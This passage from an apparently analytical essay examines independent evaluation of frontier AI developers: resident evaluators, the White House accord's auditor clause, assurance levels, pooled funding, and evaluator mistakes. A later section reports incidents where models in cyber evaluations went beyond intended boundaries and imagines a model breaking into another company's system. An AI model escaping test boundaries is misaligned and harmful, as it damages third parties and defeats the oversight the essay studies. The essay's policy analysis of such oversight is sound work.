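Residents may become less willing to report what they find, because they eat lunch with the company's staff, hear good explanations for every delay and may want a job there. Evaluators who have spent months learning one company's systems are also attractive recruits, as the PCAOB's inspectors were to KPMG.

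DeAngelo's two probabilities show how much softening would cancel the benefit. Suppose an outside evaluator finds 30% of serious faults and reports 90% of those, so readers learn of 27%. A resident evaluator finds 70% and reports only 60%, so readers learn of 42%. The resident is more useful as long as it reports more than about 39% of the faults it finds. These figures are invented, but they suggest that residence is worth trying if it greatly improves discovery, even if it makes evaluators somewhat less independent.

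However, readers may trust a resident evaluator more than they should. A report that omits 40% of the faults its author knows about could falsely reassure them, particularly if they assume that an evaluator working on site has seen everything.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have rotating teams of examiners. He says the six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some areas unexamined. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic and calls the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" that people have been asking for.

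Krell is right about the numbers, though Anthropic could fix that by admitting more people. More importantly, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Rotating individual staff would reduce the risk of friendships and job offers, but METR would still want Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

Even an excellent resident can't answer every question. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to draw many conclusions from test results about behaviour outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says the problem is worse when evaluators test several agents together instead of one model. Independence can't make up for these limits, and a report should state them.

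### The White House accord's auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. It commits each company to four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The third layer, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", checks the same controls. The fourth, an independent committee of the company's directors, oversees the other three and receives the auditor's reports.

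The committee is a useful addition because it gives an outside auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work the auditor criticises. American audit committees do something similar for company accounts. But the directors still answer to the company's shareholders, not the public.

Moreover, the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A company that aims to detect only the most obvious attacks, and does so reliably, could still get a good report. The certificate for AI management systems has much the same limitation.

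Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. Each can satisfy the auditor clause in its own way, so readers will have trouble comparing the results. For example, Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's six-week project with Transluce could presumably both count.

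The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text says that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, so the accord's main value may be as a public commitment that legislators can quote.

### What evaluators and researchers want instead

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to admit several groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the same company.

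These requests are a good standard for judging the arrangements so far. Anthropic gives METR roughly the access requested, but its approval of what SecureBio publishes and its joint business with Accenture fall short. OpenAI has given several groups access, as the researchers want, but less than its own staff have. Neither company faces a penalty for ignoring the requests. Evaluators could jointly refuse to work on worse terms, but that would be difficult for any group that needs the work.

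Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. Like the letter, it is voluntary, but it could gain some force in California, where the Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards when it sets the criteria for IVOs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes much further, proposing four "AI Assurance Levels" that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies more on what the company supplies than at higher levels, and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January 2026. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't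 yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out any significant deception by the company.

METR's place inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, while Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1. Without these labels, a reader could treat the two as equivalent because both companies call their evaluators "embedded". The labels would be less helpful if evaluators assigned their own, since a generous evaluator could make its audits look more thorough than they were.

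Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. California dropped the cooling-off period for auditors who leave to join a developer. Standard contract terms, which Manheim and colleagues proposed for confidentiality agreements, would stop developers from shopping for an auditor that accepts worse conditions. Audit conclusions would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held.

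Disclosing that an auditor earns, say, 60% of its income from one developer would inform readers but wouldn't reduce the auditor's dependence on that developer. Limiting the percentage of income an auditor can earn from one client would reduce it, although a new auditor with only one or two clients might not be able to comply. A ban on owning stock in clients would be much easier to follow.

To enforce the rules, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is a better plan for checking compliance than the letter or the accord offers, but the body doesn't exist. They suggest that, in the meantime, companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public reviews of auditors' quality. Several people behind the proposal work for evaluators,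 including METR and Apollo, and would probably gain from more demand for audits, though they would also be subject to the discipline they recommend.

In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries wrote a separate letter, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that voluntary commitments aren't enough. They want a body to set standards for isolating advanced models from outside networks and publish a register of serious incidents.

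### Paying evaluators from a common pool

If developers paid into a fund and the fund paid the evaluators, no single developer could withhold an evaluator's fee. The Gujarat experiment paid its auditors this way, and also assigned them at random and back-checked their work.

Supporters include the think-tank researcher Caroline Siegel-Singh and Anthropic, although Anthropic pays Accenture itself. Anthropic said that it did so because the work was urgent and no settled system for funding evaluators existed, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund that the leading developers would pay into. It argues that donations have helped but are too small and unpredictable to support a large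 field of evaluators.

An evaluator that earns $10M a year, half of it from one developer, loses $5M if that developer drops it. Suppose the same $10M comes instead from a fund to which five developers contribute equally. If one developer leaves and the fund cuts all its grants by the same share, the evaluator loses $2M and the other evaluators bear the rest of the loss. This weakens the developer's leverage but doesn't remove it, and three developers could together threaten to withdraw 60% of the money. A compulsory levy would prevent this, as it does for the PCAOB.

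The Tech Policy Press article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. The Forum knows the field and could move quickly, but its members are the developers. If they chose the evaluators as a group, each would have an interest in choosing lenient ones. A board without ties to the developers would therefore need to make the grants.

Pooling wouldn't remove the pressure that Bauer-Kahan describes. METR takes no fees, so a fund would barely change its need for access. A developer could pay its full share into the fund and still refuse to admit an evaluator that had criticised it. The fund would work much better if it also assigned the evaluators and developers had to admit them.

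### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Evaluators handle dangerous models and confidential information, so their errors can harm people. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in cyber evaluations where models went beyond the intended boundaries. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. It noted that such tests sometimes deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

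Responsibility for such an incident may be hard to assign. Suppose a developer supplies a model with its safeguards switched off, the evaluator mistakenly leaves a test computer connected to the internet, and the model breaks into another company's system. The evaluator was careless, but the developer may have failed to check the test setup or to warn the evaluator what the model could do. Each has a reason to blame the other, so neither is a good judge of the case. The victim could sue, but it would first have to learn where the attack came from.

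At present, much depends on evaluators reporting their own mistakes. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept them secret.

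A developer can punish a careless evaluator by withdrawing access. Sometimes it should, since an evaluator that can't protect confidential information shouldn't have it. But the developer could also use a small lapse as an excuse to get rid of a strict evaluator. The public would struggle to tell the two cases apart, especially if a confidentiality agreement prevented the evaluator from defending itself.

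An outside overseer could investigate without that conflict. California's new registry may not help much, because a test of whether a model can break into computers probably isn't a "covered audit" under AB 1405. The register of incidents that the 400 scientists want could include failures by evaluators as well as developers. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, didn't sign their letter because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering errors rather than a threat to humanity's existence. But if he is right, it is even more important to check how evaluators build and secure their tests.

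Harsh penalties could discourage evaluators from doing risky but necessary work. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established best practices. If something unexpected happened during a test, for example, the evaluator would be protected only if it had properly isolated the test system. Somebody would first have to write down those practices, and the overseer would need enough technical skill to recognise when an evaluator had ignored them.

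Congress is considering a bill that could lead to such an overseer. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, includes provisions on independent verification organisations. The nonprofit Fathom, which helped with the bill's language, had earlier proposed that the government license these organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight the organisations could become dependent on the large developers and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licensing authority could also suspend a careless evaluator, so that the decision would not be left to the developer being evaluated.
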